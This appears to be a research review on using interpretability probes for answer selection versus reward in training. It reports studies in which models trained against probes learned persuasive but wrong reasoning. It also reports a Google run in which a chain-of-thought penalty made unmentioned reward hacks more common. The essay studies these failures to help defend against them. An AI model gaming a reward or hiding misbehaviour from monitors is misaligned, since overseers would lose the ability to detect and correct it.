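Refitting is a useful test because it distinguishes two ways a probe can fail. If the old probe does badly and a new one does well, the information is still in the activations but has moved. If the new probe also does badly, a linear probe can no longer recover the information. Either way, the developers need new labels from a source other than the probe.

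### Why these experiments can't compare selection with training

Selecting answers with SWIFT improved mathematics results up to n = 64, while training with the 8B probe produced a poor policy. These results don't show that selection is the safer use of a probe, because the two probes predict different things, were applied to different models and were trained on different labels. The experiments also differ in optimization pressure, which best-of-64 caps but a KL penalty does not.

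If training gives a worse result than selection, the cause could be a worse probe, stronger pressure, or text that the base model would almost never write. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to use the same frozen probe, starting model and questions for both methods, and measure the true reward at several values of n and at several training checkpoints. KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, so comparing the true reward at equal probe scores would be more informative than comparing it at equal KL.

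## Experiments that use one probe both to select and to train

Two studies from 2026 each used the same probes to select answers and to train a model, and they reached opposite results. On arithmetic puzzles, a probe that was very good at selecting answers ruined the model when it supplied the training reward. On factual writing, training against probes worked better than selecting with them.

### One probe on arithmetic puzzles

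*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, used the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B on a puzzle called Countdown. The model gets three or four numbers and must write an equation that uses each exactly once to reach a target. A program scores the answer 1 if the equation is correct, 0.1 if it is readable but wrong, and 0 if the program finds no equation.

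They began with a fine-tuned model that solved about 29% of the puzzles. Training it on the checker's score for 100 steps raised this to about 55%. They then fitted a linear probe to predict whether the checker-trained model's answer would be correct, using its activations at the end of its reasoning, just before it writes the answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.98 overall and averaged 0.93 among answers to the same puzzle. The 0.93 is far above the 0.65 that Xi and colleagues found on factual questions.

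On 406 held-out puzzles, best-of-16 by probe score raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain was 8.6 points. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers was no more accurate than sampling until an answer scored above 0.95, up to a limit of 16, which reached 67.5% with an average of only 6.3 samples.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained two models for 100 steps with the probe's probability as the reward. Run A started from the checker-trained model, so it had the same starting model and probe as the best-of-16 test. Run B started from the fine-tuned model.

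| Step | Run A: probe | Run A: checker | Run A: reported KL | Run B: probe | Run B: checker | Run B: reported KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.00 | 0.471 | 0.298 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.08 | 0.863 | 0.190 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.553 | 0.525 | 0.10 | 0.925 | 0.207 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.23 | 0.957 | 0.215 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.26 | 0.990 | 0.203 | 0.29 |
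| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.37 | 0.990 | 0.166 | 0.54 |

The checker columns probably include the 0.1 credit for readable wrong equations, so the collapse was worse than it looks. In a separate test, the final model from run A solved 23.6% of the puzzles on its first answer, and the one from run B solved 7.3%. A model that is right 7.3% of the time and otherwise writes readable wrong equations would score 0.073 + 0.1 · 0.927 = 0.166, which matches the last entry for run B.

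### Early stopping on the two runs

Suppose a designer tests the model every 20 steps and stops after two tests without a new best score. In run A, the best score comes at step 20 and the scores at steps 40 and 60 are lower, so the designer goes back to the step-20 checkpoint. In run B, the scores at steps 20 and 40 are both below the starting score, so the designer goes back to the starting model. Zhang and colleagues tested a different rule, which stops after two falls in a row. That rule would have let run B continue to the end, because its score rose slightly between steps 20 and 40.

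Early stopping would have prevented the damage but gained almost nothing. For training on this probe score alone, the best number of steps was close to zero, and Run A's peak is only 0.01 above its starting score. If each figure is an average over 128 answers, the training batch size, its standard error is about 0.04, so the peak may be noise. Best-of-16 gained 12 points with the same probe and starting model.

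### What the reported KL measures

At face value, run A collapsed at 0.37 nats, a fifth of the 1.84 nats that the formula gives for best-of-16. But Yeung and Ramaswamy don't state how they measured KL. *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, a project handout for the same course, Stanford CS 224R, defines the KL penalty over whole responses. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library describes summing the KL over all the tokens in an answer. Either convention would make their figures comparable with 1.84 nats.

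The reported values seem too small for that. Suppose we flip a coin for each answer, with the probe's score as the probability of heads. Run A raised the overall chance of heads from 0.452 to 0.991, and the KL divergence between two coins with those probabilities is 0.74 nats. If the score is a fixed function of the text, the data-processing inequality implies that the KL divergence between the two policies is at least 0.74 nats, which is twice the reported value. For run B, the minimum is 0.70 nats and the reported value is 0.54.

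One possible explanation is that the KL figures are averages per token. A 200-token answer would then have moved about 74 nats, some 40 times as far as best-of-16. Another is that the score was not fixed, because Yeung and Ramaswamy computed it with a copy of the model that they reloaded from the latest checkpoint in each round. Some of the rise may therefore have come from changes in the activations for the same text. Either way, the table doesn't show that training caused the damage with less KL than best-of-16, and KL is a poor measure for comparing methods.

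### What the model learned to write

After run B, the model wrote reasoning that looked careful but led to wrong equations. For example, given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, it offered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrasing, such as "step by step", "therefore" and numbered steps. In the checker-trained model, 15% of answers used at least three kinds, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. After run B, every answer used at least three, and the correlation was 0.03.

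This looks like causal Goodhart. Orderly phrasing was a sign of correct work in the probe's training data, but producing more of it didn't make the work correct. Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't test whether adding the phrases to wrong answers raised the score, so the phrasing may be only part of why the probe scored wrong answers highly.

They report that in run A, the model learned a different exploit, which was to write many answers one after another. This can't have raised the reward directly, because the probe's score is set before the first answer begins, so it was more likely a side effect.

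They also argue that training made the probe's direction influence the model's answers. Before run A, adding the direction to the activations affected accuracy about as much as adding a random direction. After run A, at one of the three strengths tested, accuracy was 8.3 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one. This evidence is weak because, with about 97 prompts, the standard error of that difference is around six points. Most of the gap also came from the random direction lowering accuracy, from 23.7% to 17.0%, while the probe's direction raised it only to 25.3%.

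### Keeping the checker in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy tested two hybrids that use both the probe and the checker, each for 100 steps from the fine-tuned model. In one, the reward is the probe's score multiplied by the checker's, so a wrong answer can earn at most 0.1, whatever its probe score. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training on the checker alone. The difference was not statistically significant when they counted one answer per puzzle.

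Unlike training on the checker alone, multiplying the scores can reward a wrong answer more than a correct one. For example, a correct answer with a probe score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05, while a wrong but readable answer with a probe score of 0.99 gets 0.099.

In the other hybrid, the model writes eight answers to each puzzle, and the update uses only the four with the highest probe scores. The checker still supplies their rewards. This may correct the probe's mistakes, because a wrong answer that the probe overrates stays in the group and gets a low reward. Accuracy was 59.8%, again not clearly better than with the checker alone. The average number of answers per sample fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which Yeung and Ramaswamy describe as a habit of committing early. An average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of samples contained no answer.

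They propose a third use but didn't test it. Policy-gradient training usually subtracts a baseline from each reward to reduce noise, and the average probe score of the other answers to the same puzzle could serve as that baseline. A baseline that doesn't depend on the answer being judged leaves the expected update unchanged, so training doesn't reward the model for raising the probe's score.

All three designs need the checker's result on the answers used for training. They show that an exact reward can keep a probe from doing harm, but they don't help a designer who wants the probe because no such reward is available. A hybrid also needs a measure of success that is independent of the probe. *Drop the Act* (2026) filters training with a probe for "performative" reasoning (reasoning for show), and its reported performativity ratio also comes from a frozen probe. A better ratio could therefore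 mean less performative reasoning or reasoning that the probe fails to flag.

Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer the less its score feeds into the policy's updates. Their experiments fit that rule, but they also differ in optimization pressure, and only best-of-16 caps that pressure. Testing selection at n = 1,000 would help separate the two explanations. Yeung and Ramaswamy don't report the average probe score of the selected answers, which we would need to compare selection with training at equal scores.

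Selection doesn't always help, either. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used internal features of a robot-control model to choose among candidate actions. The chosen actions scored much higher on those features than random choices, but the robot didn't succeed more often.

### Probes for false claims

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to reduce false claims in long factual answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards, works in four steps:

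1. A probe marks the factual claims in an answer.
2. Another probe estimates whether each claim is false and flags those that score at least 0.7.
3. For each flagged claim, the model decides whether to maintain, correct or retract it, and writes a short passage doing so.
4. A reward probe scores the passage, with separate probes for corrections and retractions.

The reward probes are larger than a linear probe and use attention to combine information from the whole passage. Prasad and colleagues trained them on about 489,000 corrections and 138,000 retractions, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled using web search. Gemini also graded the final results, so its verdicts serve as the true reward. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand. An error that Gemini makes consistently could affect both the probes and the test, which can't happen with an exact arithmetic checker.

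The probe score is only part of the reward. The starting model also judges whether each passage is readable and specific, and whether it does what it was meant to do. Unreadable passages earn −0.2, and vague ones earn 0. For passages that pass these checks, the researchers clip the probe's score to between 0.1 and 0.95. They then multiply the score of retractions by 0.65, because retracting is easier than correcting. They also adjust a penalty during training to keep corrections at about 60% of the passages.

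The activations for the reward came from a frozen copy of the starting model. Training lasted 360 steps with a KL penalty, but at step 192 the researchers reset the penalty's reference model to the current policy. The penalty therefore didn't limit the total distance from the starting model.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer false claims than the starting model when the trained model uses best-of-32 and inserts its corrections and retractions as it writes. Their detailed results allow us to reconstruct the figure, averaging over three random seeds:

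- The starting model makes 17.5 false claims per answer.
- The trained model makes 15.8 without any insertions, a reduction of 10%.
- With insertions, it makes 9.6, which removes another 35% of the original total.
- The insertions resolve 3.1 of those but wrongly change 0.9 true claims. This leaves a net 7.4 and accounts for the last 13%.

The largest part comes from how insertions affect the text that follows. Once a model has corrected itself, it builds less on the error and may become more careful. Much of this effect doesn't require training. Prasad and colleagues found that insertions alone led the untrained model to make about a quarter fewer false claims.

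The 58% also depends on counting retracted claims as resolved, although readers still see the false statement followed by a retraction. The detection probes catch only about 56% of the trained model's false claims, so the rest remain without comment.

Best-of-32 adds very little after training. By the same calculation, the reduction is 31% for the untrained model with detection and insertions, 57% for the trained model, and 58% for the trained model with best-of-32. Training therefore added about 25 points and best-of-32 about one more.

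The side effects were mostly small. Without insertions, the trained model made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it didn't reduce errors by saying less. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With insertions, about 3% of answers went off course. In one, the user had asked about a real court case. The model issued a retraction saying the case didn't exist, then kept discussing it and retracting what it said.

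### Selecting and training with the same probes

The table compares selection and training without insertions in the text. The columns for false claims give percentages of the false claims that the detection probes caught. The last column gives the percentage of wrongly flagged true claims that the model kept.

| Model and selection | False claims corrected | False claims retracted | True claims left standing |
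|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, n = 1 | 4.2 | 12.9 | 37.1 |
| Starting model, n = 32 | 11.4 | 19.3 | 2.8 |
| Starting model, n = 256 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| 60 training steps, n = 1 | 2.6 | 50.3 | 5.4 |
| 300 training steps, n = 1 | 13.5 | 42.8 | under 0.5 |
| 360 training steps, n = 1 | 16.5 | 35.7 | 0.0 |
| 360 training steps, n = 32 | 22.9 | 32.4 | 0.0 |

Best-of-n selection kept improving up to n = 256, where it resolved about 34% of the detected false claims. The trained model resolved 52% with a single sample, but most of that advantage came from retractions. For corrections, which require the model to know the right answer, 360 steps of training did only slightly better than best-of-256 from the starting model.

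The probes were still useful for selection after training. Best-of-32 raised the trained model's share of corrections from 16.5% to 22.9%, and it worked equally well with activations from the frozen model or the trained one. In run A of the arithmetic study, by contrast, the average probe score reached 0.991, which left little room to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

The KL formula for best-of-n gives only an upper limit here, 2.50 nats at n = 32 and 4.55 at n = 256, because the selection has two stages. The model writes n passages, a vote picks the most common action, and the probe then picks the best passage with that action. The limit holds because any rule that picks one of n draws can return an output from a given set only if the draws include one, and best-of-n always does so when the set consists of the top-ranked outputs. If one action is much more common than the others,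 the KL divergence is close to the formula's value. If the three actions are equally common, the probe chooses from only a little over a third of the passages, which lowers the divergence by about ln 3, or 1.1 nats.

The vote also makes the model less likely to maintain true claims that were wrongly flagged. The starting model maintained 37% of them, but with n = 256 it maintained almost none. The same thing happened when Prasad and colleagues replaced the probe scores with written ratings by Gemma, because the vote determines the action before any scores are used. Training had a similar effect, but there the reason was that maintaining a claim never earns a reward, even when the claim is true. The harm is limited, since the detection probe wrongly flags only about 1.2 true claims per answer.

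The best stopping point depends on how much a correction is worth compared with a retraction. The total share of false claims resolved was 53% at step 60, 56% at step 300 and 52% at step 360, and it fell between steps 300 and 360 in all three seeds. A designer who valued both equally would therefore stop at about step 300. Corrections alone were still rising at step 360, so a designer who cared mainly about them would continue.

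### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in so many ways that no single explanation stands out.

| Difference | Arithmetic puzzles | False claims | Evidence about its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 0.5 billion parameters | 12 billion | None from either study |
| Probe | Linear | Attention over many tokens | Linear probes have trained better policies elsewhere |
| Model supplying activations | Reloaded from latest checkpoint | Frozen starting model | No direct comparison |
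| Text the probe covers | Reasoning before the answer | The complete correction or retraction | None |
| Other parts of the reward | Small KL penalty | Judges, score limits and a KL penalty | An exact checker prevented collapse on the puzzles |
| Easy honest option | None | Retract the claim | Indirect, from the training curve |

Xie and colleagues showed with their 1.7B probe that a linear probe on a small model can work as a reward. Their rubrics typically had seven or eight criteria per question, which may have made it harder for one persuasive style to raise the whole score. This is a conjecture, and nobody has tried the same design on a policy as small as Yeung and Ramaswamy's.

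Goodfire attributes its success mainly to freezing the scoring model. Prasad and colleagues say that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. But a frozen scorer rules out changing representations as a way to change the score, so their experiment doesn't compare the two. It shows that a frozen scorer can work alongside the other safeguards. In the arithmetic study, the reloaded scorer may have let the scores drift, but the stock phrasing and wrong equations show that the text changed too. A frozen scorer might not have given that text a low score.

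Where the probe takes its activations seems at least as important. The arithmetic reward is already fixed when the model starts its answer, so writing a wrong equation after convincing reasoning does not lower it. This is harmless in best-of-n, where the starting model's answers usually follow from its reasoning, but training can weaken the link between the two. Goodfire's reward probes cover the complete correction, including the new claim. Neither study varied this choice.

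The extra judges probably helped keep Gemma's text readable and specific. The hybrids in the arithmetic study support the broader idea that adding another reward can limit exploitation of a probe, although an exact checker is a much stronger constraint than a judge of readability. The orderly wrong answers from run B might well have passed Goodfire's checks. Capping the probe's score at 0.95 would not have prevented run A's failure either, since the average probe score was still below that cap, at 0.947, when the checker's score had already fallen to 0.385.

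Goodfire's model had an easy honest option, which may explain much of the method's success. It could retract a claim by saying which part it doubted, without knowing the truth. In the data used to train the probes, 69% of the starting model's retractions were correct, but only 15% of its corrections were. The model learned to retract first. By step 60, it correctly retracted half of the detected false claims and corrected fewer than before training. Countdown has no equivalent of retracting, so the model has to solve the puzzle. Honest improvement was still possible, since training on the checker from run B's starting point raised accuracy by about 26 points in 100 steps. But under the probe reward, the model evidently found the phrasing before it found a way to solve more puzzles.

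A failed experiment by Prasad and colleagues suggests that an easy task isn't enough when the score is poor. Using an earlier version of their method, they trained a policy on Gemma's written ratings of its own passages, and the policy made more false claims than before. They attribute this to Gemma's weak ability to tell good passages from bad ones. In best-of-256 sampling, its ratings resolved only 22% of the detected false claims, compared with 34% for the probes. They didn't repeat the training run with the final method because of its cost, so other differences between the two versions may have contributed to the failure.

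The arithmetic study would be cheaper to extend, since its two probe-reward runs and their tests cost about $185. Repeating run A with a frozen scorer would show how much the reloading mattered, and moving the probe to the end of the written equation would test the effect of its position. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest training the probe on correct and incorrect solutions rewritten in the same neutral style, so that orderly phrasing no longer predicts the label. They don't know whether such a probe would be as accurate.

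## Setting a budget when a probe score is the target

Suppose a company wants its model's answers to score highly on a probe for honesty. Reviewers have labelled a large sample of the model's ordinary answers and judged about 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. The company plans a trial in which staff will read every answer before anyone relies on it, so it can tolerate 1 unacceptable answer in 200. It can therefore let optimization make unacceptable answers up to 50 times as common, since 50/10,000 is 1/200.

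This factor sets both selection budgets. Best-of-n makes any group of answers at most n times as likely, so n can be as high as 50. For a quantilizer, the factor is 1/q, so q can be as low as 0.02.

| Rule | Drafts per answer | KL (nats, without ties) | Mean quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 50 | 2.93 | 0.980 |
| Random pick from the best 10 of 500 | 500 | 3.6 | 0.989 |
| Exact quantilizer, q = 0.02 | – | 3.91 | 0.990 |

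All three rules have the same worst case, and the quantilizer's slightly higher mean quantile probably doesn't justify ten times as many drafts.

However bad the probe is, best-of-50 returns an unacceptable answer at most 1 time in 200. It can do so only if at least one of the 50 drafts is unacceptable, and the chance of that is at most 50/10,000. The rate rises to about 1 in 200 if the probe gives unacceptable answers the highest scores, and stays at 1 in 10,000 if the scores are pure noise. The company could therefore set n before training the probe and keep the same n if it later switched to a probe for human approval. The proofs for quantilizers give the same limit.

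The limit is an average over prompts, though. Suppose all the unacceptable answers come from 1% of prompts, say those about medicines. The base rate on those prompts is then 1 in 100, and best-of-50 could give an unacceptable answer to about 40% of them while the overall rate stayed below 1 in 200. If the company wants the limit to hold for each subject, it needs a separate estimate for each. In this example, the base model already exceeds the limit on medicines, so the company would have to improve the model before doing any selection.

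### How many labels the base rate takes

Reviewers must label many answers to establish a rate of 1 in 10,000. If they label N random answers and find none unacceptable, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. To justify n = 50, they would need 30,000 labels with no unacceptable answers. With 3,000 such labels, they could rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000, which allows n = 5 or q = 0.2.

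If a company labels 30,000 answers and finds three unacceptable ones, its best estimate of the rate is 1 in 10,000. But the 95% upper limit is about 1 in 3,900, so a cautious company would set n at 19.

Labelling only the selected answers requires one-fiftieth as many labels. The company could run best-of-50 with its actual probe on 600 prompts and have reviewers label the 600 winners. If none is unacceptable, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of unacceptable answers after selection is below 1 in 200. However, this result applies only to that probe. The larger sample from the base distribution remains valid when the probe changes, so it may be the better choice for a company that expects to refit its probe often. Neither result still holds if the base model changes or users start asking different kinds of questions.

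Neither sample helps with harms that reviewers can't recognize. If every reviewer accepts a subtle lie, the estimate leaves it out, and selection can still make it 50 times as common. Quantilization therefore needs a base distribution that designers have reason to trust, as well as an estimate of its rare harms. Best-of-n needs both too if designers want to use n as a safety limit.

### The equivalent KL limit

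Reinforcement learning has no n to set, so the company might try to get the same protection from a limit on KL divergence. Raising the probability of unacceptable answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200 takes at least

0.005 · ln 50 + 0.995 · ln(0.995/0.9999) ≈ 0.0147 nats.

The limit must be this small to guarantee that at most 1 in 200 answers is unacceptable. It is about 200 times smaller than the KL divergence of best-of-50, which is 2.93 nats. A policy with a budget of 2.93 nats could give unacceptable answers 39% of the time.

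A KL limit of 0.0147 nats would leave little room for improvement. If the probe's raw scores are normally distributed, training can raise their average by at most 0.17 standard deviations under this limit, compared with 2.25 for best-of-50. A company that trains on the probe will therefore almost certainly use a looser limit and rely on testing to catch unacceptable answers.

### Labels for choosing n or a stopping point

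The factor of 50 only sets an upper limit on n, and the company needs true-reward labels to find the best n within it. If honesty peaks at n = 12, the company should use 12, but if honesty is still rising at n = 50, the company should still stop there.

Without such labels, a small n is a sensible default, because each further draft adds less to the score while the worst-case risk grows almost in proportion to n. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-10 gives 68% of the gain in probe score that best-of-50 gives, with about a fifth of the worst-case risk.

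Early stopping needs such labels at every checkpoint, and the right labels may not exist for a concept such as honesty. A reviewer can check whether a statement is false, but whether it is dishonest also depends on what information the model holds internally. The reviewer can't see that information, and the probe was supposed to reveal it.

Approval is easier to label, since people can say whether they like an answer. But designers usually want the approval that people would still give after checking the answer, which takes longer to collect. Designers also take a risk if they use the same raters to label the probe's training data and to decide when to stop. If the raters like flattery, it will raise both the probe score and the labels used for stopping, so the stopping rule won't detect it.

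The company could use a second probe in place of the missing labels. But keeping the checkpoint that scores highest on that probe means selecting on it, so the company needs a different method for the final check.

### Order and size of scores

Best-of-n and quantilization depend only on the order of the scores, so they select the same answers whether they use a probe's raw scores (logits) or its probabilities. For the same reason, probabilities that are far too high for every answer do no harm if the probe still ranks the answers correctly.

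Reinforcement learning maximizes an average, so the size of the scores matters. Suppose a model can write in two styles. Plain answers always have a raw score of 3, which is a probability of 0.95. Elaborate answers have a raw score of 8 half the time and 0 the other half, or probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.5. The averages are:

| Style | Average raw score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 0.95 |
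| Elaborate | 4 | 0.75 |

Training favours the elaborate style when it uses the raw score and the plain style when it uses the probability. On either scale, best-of-n would choose an elaborate draft with a score of 8 over any plain draft and discard the elaborate drafts that scored 0.

Even best-of-n depends on whether the designers use raw scores or probabilities when the probe scores each token separately and they average the results. Suppose one two-token answer has raw scores of 6 and −2, and another has 1 and 1. The first has the higher average raw score (2 against 1), but the second has the higher average probability (0.73 against 0.56). The company should therefore choose a scale before it tests the probe. For honesty, averaging is doubtful on either scale, because one lie in a long answer barely changes the average.

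Saturated probabilities also create ties. Many AI systems store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds any probability above about 0.998 to exactly 1, so every raw score above about 6.2 produces the same probability. If a tenth of the model's answers score that high, a quantilizer with q = 0.02 that treats ties equally will pick at random from that whole tenth. It makes no answer more than ten times as likely, so the company gets less selection and less risk than it planned.

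Ranking by raw score removes most of these ties, but that isn't always an improvement. A raw score of 15 may be far above any score in the probe's training data, and nobody has tested whether higher scores in that range mean more honest answers. A cautious designer could cap raw scores at the highest level that the labelled data covers well and choose at random among the answers that reach it.

### Retraining on the selected answers

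Selection leaves the model's weights alone, whereas trained models can come to satisfy a probe without making the change that the designers intended.

The company may still want to train, because writing 50 drafts for every user is expensive. It could fine-tune the model on the selected answers, so that a single draft would be enough, and then use the fine-tuned model as the base for another round. Each round multiplies the cap on the density ratio by n, so three rounds at n = 16 raise it to 16³, or 4,096. If 1 in 10,000 of the original model's answers is unacceptable, a third could be unacceptable after those three rounds.

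If each fine-tuned model reproduces the selected answers' distribution exactly and the scores stay fixed, three rounds at n = 16 are the same as best-of-4,096. Choosing the best of 16 answers, each already the best of 16, amounts to choosing the best of 256, and a third round multiplies that by 16 again. The total KL divergence is 7.3 nats. Adding up the three rounds' divergences gives only 5.5, so a designer who tracked the budget that way would underestimate the total.

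With retraining, this much pressure takes three rounds of 16 drafts per training prompt, or 48 drafts instead of 4,096, so compute is no longer a reason to keep n low. To stay within a total factor of 50, the company could use n = 3, 4 and 4, which multiply to 48.

It could also label a fresh sample after each round and calculate a new budget from the result. If the rate after the first round is 1 in 5,000, the next round can use a factor of 25. This is safer, because fine-tuning never reproduces a distribution exactly and also changes the model's answers to prompts that weren't part of the selection. The product of the n's doesn't limit those changes.

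### The case for keeping probes out of training

Some researchers think developers should not optimize for a probe at all. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train a model only on its final outputs, never on how it reached them or on the tools used to find out. Developers use those tools to detect misbehavior, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them.

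Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who wrote in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* expresses this argument as a probability calculation. Suppose a training process has a 60% chance of producing an honest model, a 30% chance of producing a deceptive model that the probe would catch, and a 10% chance of producing a deceptive one that it would miss. If training on the probe eliminates the models it would catch and has no other effect, the chance of an honest model rises from 60% to 86%, but the chance of the worst outcome, an undetected deceptive model, also rises, from 10% to 14%. The essay concludes that, if this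 simple version of the argument is right, developers worried about existential risk should almost never train against such a monitor.

It then points out that the calculation ignores how training might generalize. In the example, training might turn every detectable deceptive model into an honest one, which would raise the chance of an honest model to 90% and leave the chance of undetected deception at 10%. So whether training on a probe is worthwhile depends on how much of the detectable deception it removes and how much it only hides, and these amounts can't be determined from the calculation.

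Using the probe only as a monitor doesn't avoid the problem entirely. If the developers discard every model that fails and train another until one passes, the chances are again 86% and 14%. This is still selection, although it is mild, making no kind of model more than 1.43 times as likely. But the developers see the failures. If three of ten models fail, they know something is wrong with their training process and can change it, whereas training on the probe could remove that warning.

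### The case for training on some probes

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that developers should use interpretability tools to guide training. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, without knowing in advance what the model will learn from each training example. In one case Goodfire describes, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang learns both the arithmetic and the slang. If developers could see the separate effects of each training example, they could keep the arithmetic and reject the slang.

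The best argument for training on a probe score is that outputs are only a proxy too. A grader who sees only the final answer can't distinguish an honest model from one that has learned which lies the grader misses. A probe might distinguish them, so refusing to train on internal activations may mean training on a worse measure. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on proxies for the behaviour they want, though it accepts that some of the pressure will favour hidden misbehaviour.

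Goodfire accepts that training a model directly to lower a probe's reading breaks the probe and leaves the behaviour in place. It instead proposes the method Prasad and colleagues used to reduce false claims, in which the reward is computed from a frozen copy of the model. It reports that this reward kept working over billions of tokens of training. Deliberate deception would be a harder test than factual errors.

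Byrnes is less optimistic about language models, and thinks that straightforwardly training them on interpretability tools is almost certainly a very bad idea. But Byrnes thinks a different design deserves research. In Byrnes's account of the human brain, beliefs and desires are separate and learned in different ways. For example, the belief that a distant friend is suffering can affect a person's reward without the reward directly changing the belief. If an AI system had the same separation, a reward based on a probe of its beliefs could change only its desires, so training wouldn't directly change the beliefs in ways that mislead the probe.

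Byrnes later cautioned that if the system happens to try a form of deception that the probe misses, the reward will make that deception more common. This applies to frozen copies too.

### Holding some tools back

As a compromise, Goodfire proposes using some interpretability tools in training and keeping others for testing. Developers have to run the training tools constantly, so these need to use little compute. A thorough test before release happens only once, so it can use tools that need more. Goodfire suggests training with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that people can label. For testing, it would keep activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model.

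The compromise works only if the two sets of tools fail in different ways. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, and that all of its proposed solutions are hypothetical. A critic quoted in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* objects that selection pressure moves into the parts of the model that developers don't understand. The held-out tools would have to cover those parts.

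A second linear probe fitted to the same labels at the same layer is a weak held-out test, because both probes will probably learn any mistake in the labels. A probe fitted to different labels at a different layer is better, and a direct check of behaviour is better still where one exists.

Developers should also avoid refitting the training probe repeatedly during a run. If training moves a concept away from the probe's direction, a refitted probe detects it again, and training then pushes it away from the new direction. Over many rounds, this could favour models in which no linear probe can detect the concept. Refitting once after training doesn't add this pressure.

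Best-of-n is a much easier case for both sides, because selection doesn't train the model. But the company can no longer use the honesty probe as an alarm for the answers it selects. Suppose it investigates any answer that scores in the lowest 5% of the base distribution. The winner of best-of-50 will fall in that range only if all 50 drafts do, which practically never happens, so the probe will almost never flag the winner, whether it is honest or not.

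The company should keep the scores of all 50 drafts, including the rejected ones. If the share of drafts in the alarm range rises from 5% to 15% on some subject, the model or its users' questions have changed, and the company should investigate.

### Google's experience with written reasoning

Developers face a similar choice with a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Like a probe, it can reveal misbehaviour that isn't visible in the final answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains why Google does not penalize what its models write in this reasoning. It gives the example of a training run where a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the chain of thought.

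Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small run that didn't contribute to any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the start.

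If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only a tenth. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model had improved a lot, even though it was getting worse.

Google's experiment included a comparison run, so it is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but it is weaker evidence about probes. A model can easily leave a word out of its reasoning, whereas removing a concept from its activations might also damage its ability to do the task. Training might therefore take longer to hide misbehaviour from a probe than from a monitor that reads the reasoning, but the experiment didn't test this.

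OpenAI also graded written reasoning by accident, with less obvious effects. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI's measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no change in this measure. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against serious damage because it rules out a very large effect, but warns that some plausible kinds of serious damage would fit the same results.

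Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic made the mistake of training against its models' chain of thought more than once. Redwood thinks the harm has been limited so far because the models weren't very dangerous, but similar mistakes could matter much more with later models.

A company that holds a probe back for testing needs more than a policy against training on it. It could store the probe where the training code can't access it and record every use of its scores, including to choose between checkpoints or training settings. Each such choice is a small round of selection on the probe, so the record would show how much of the budget the company has used.
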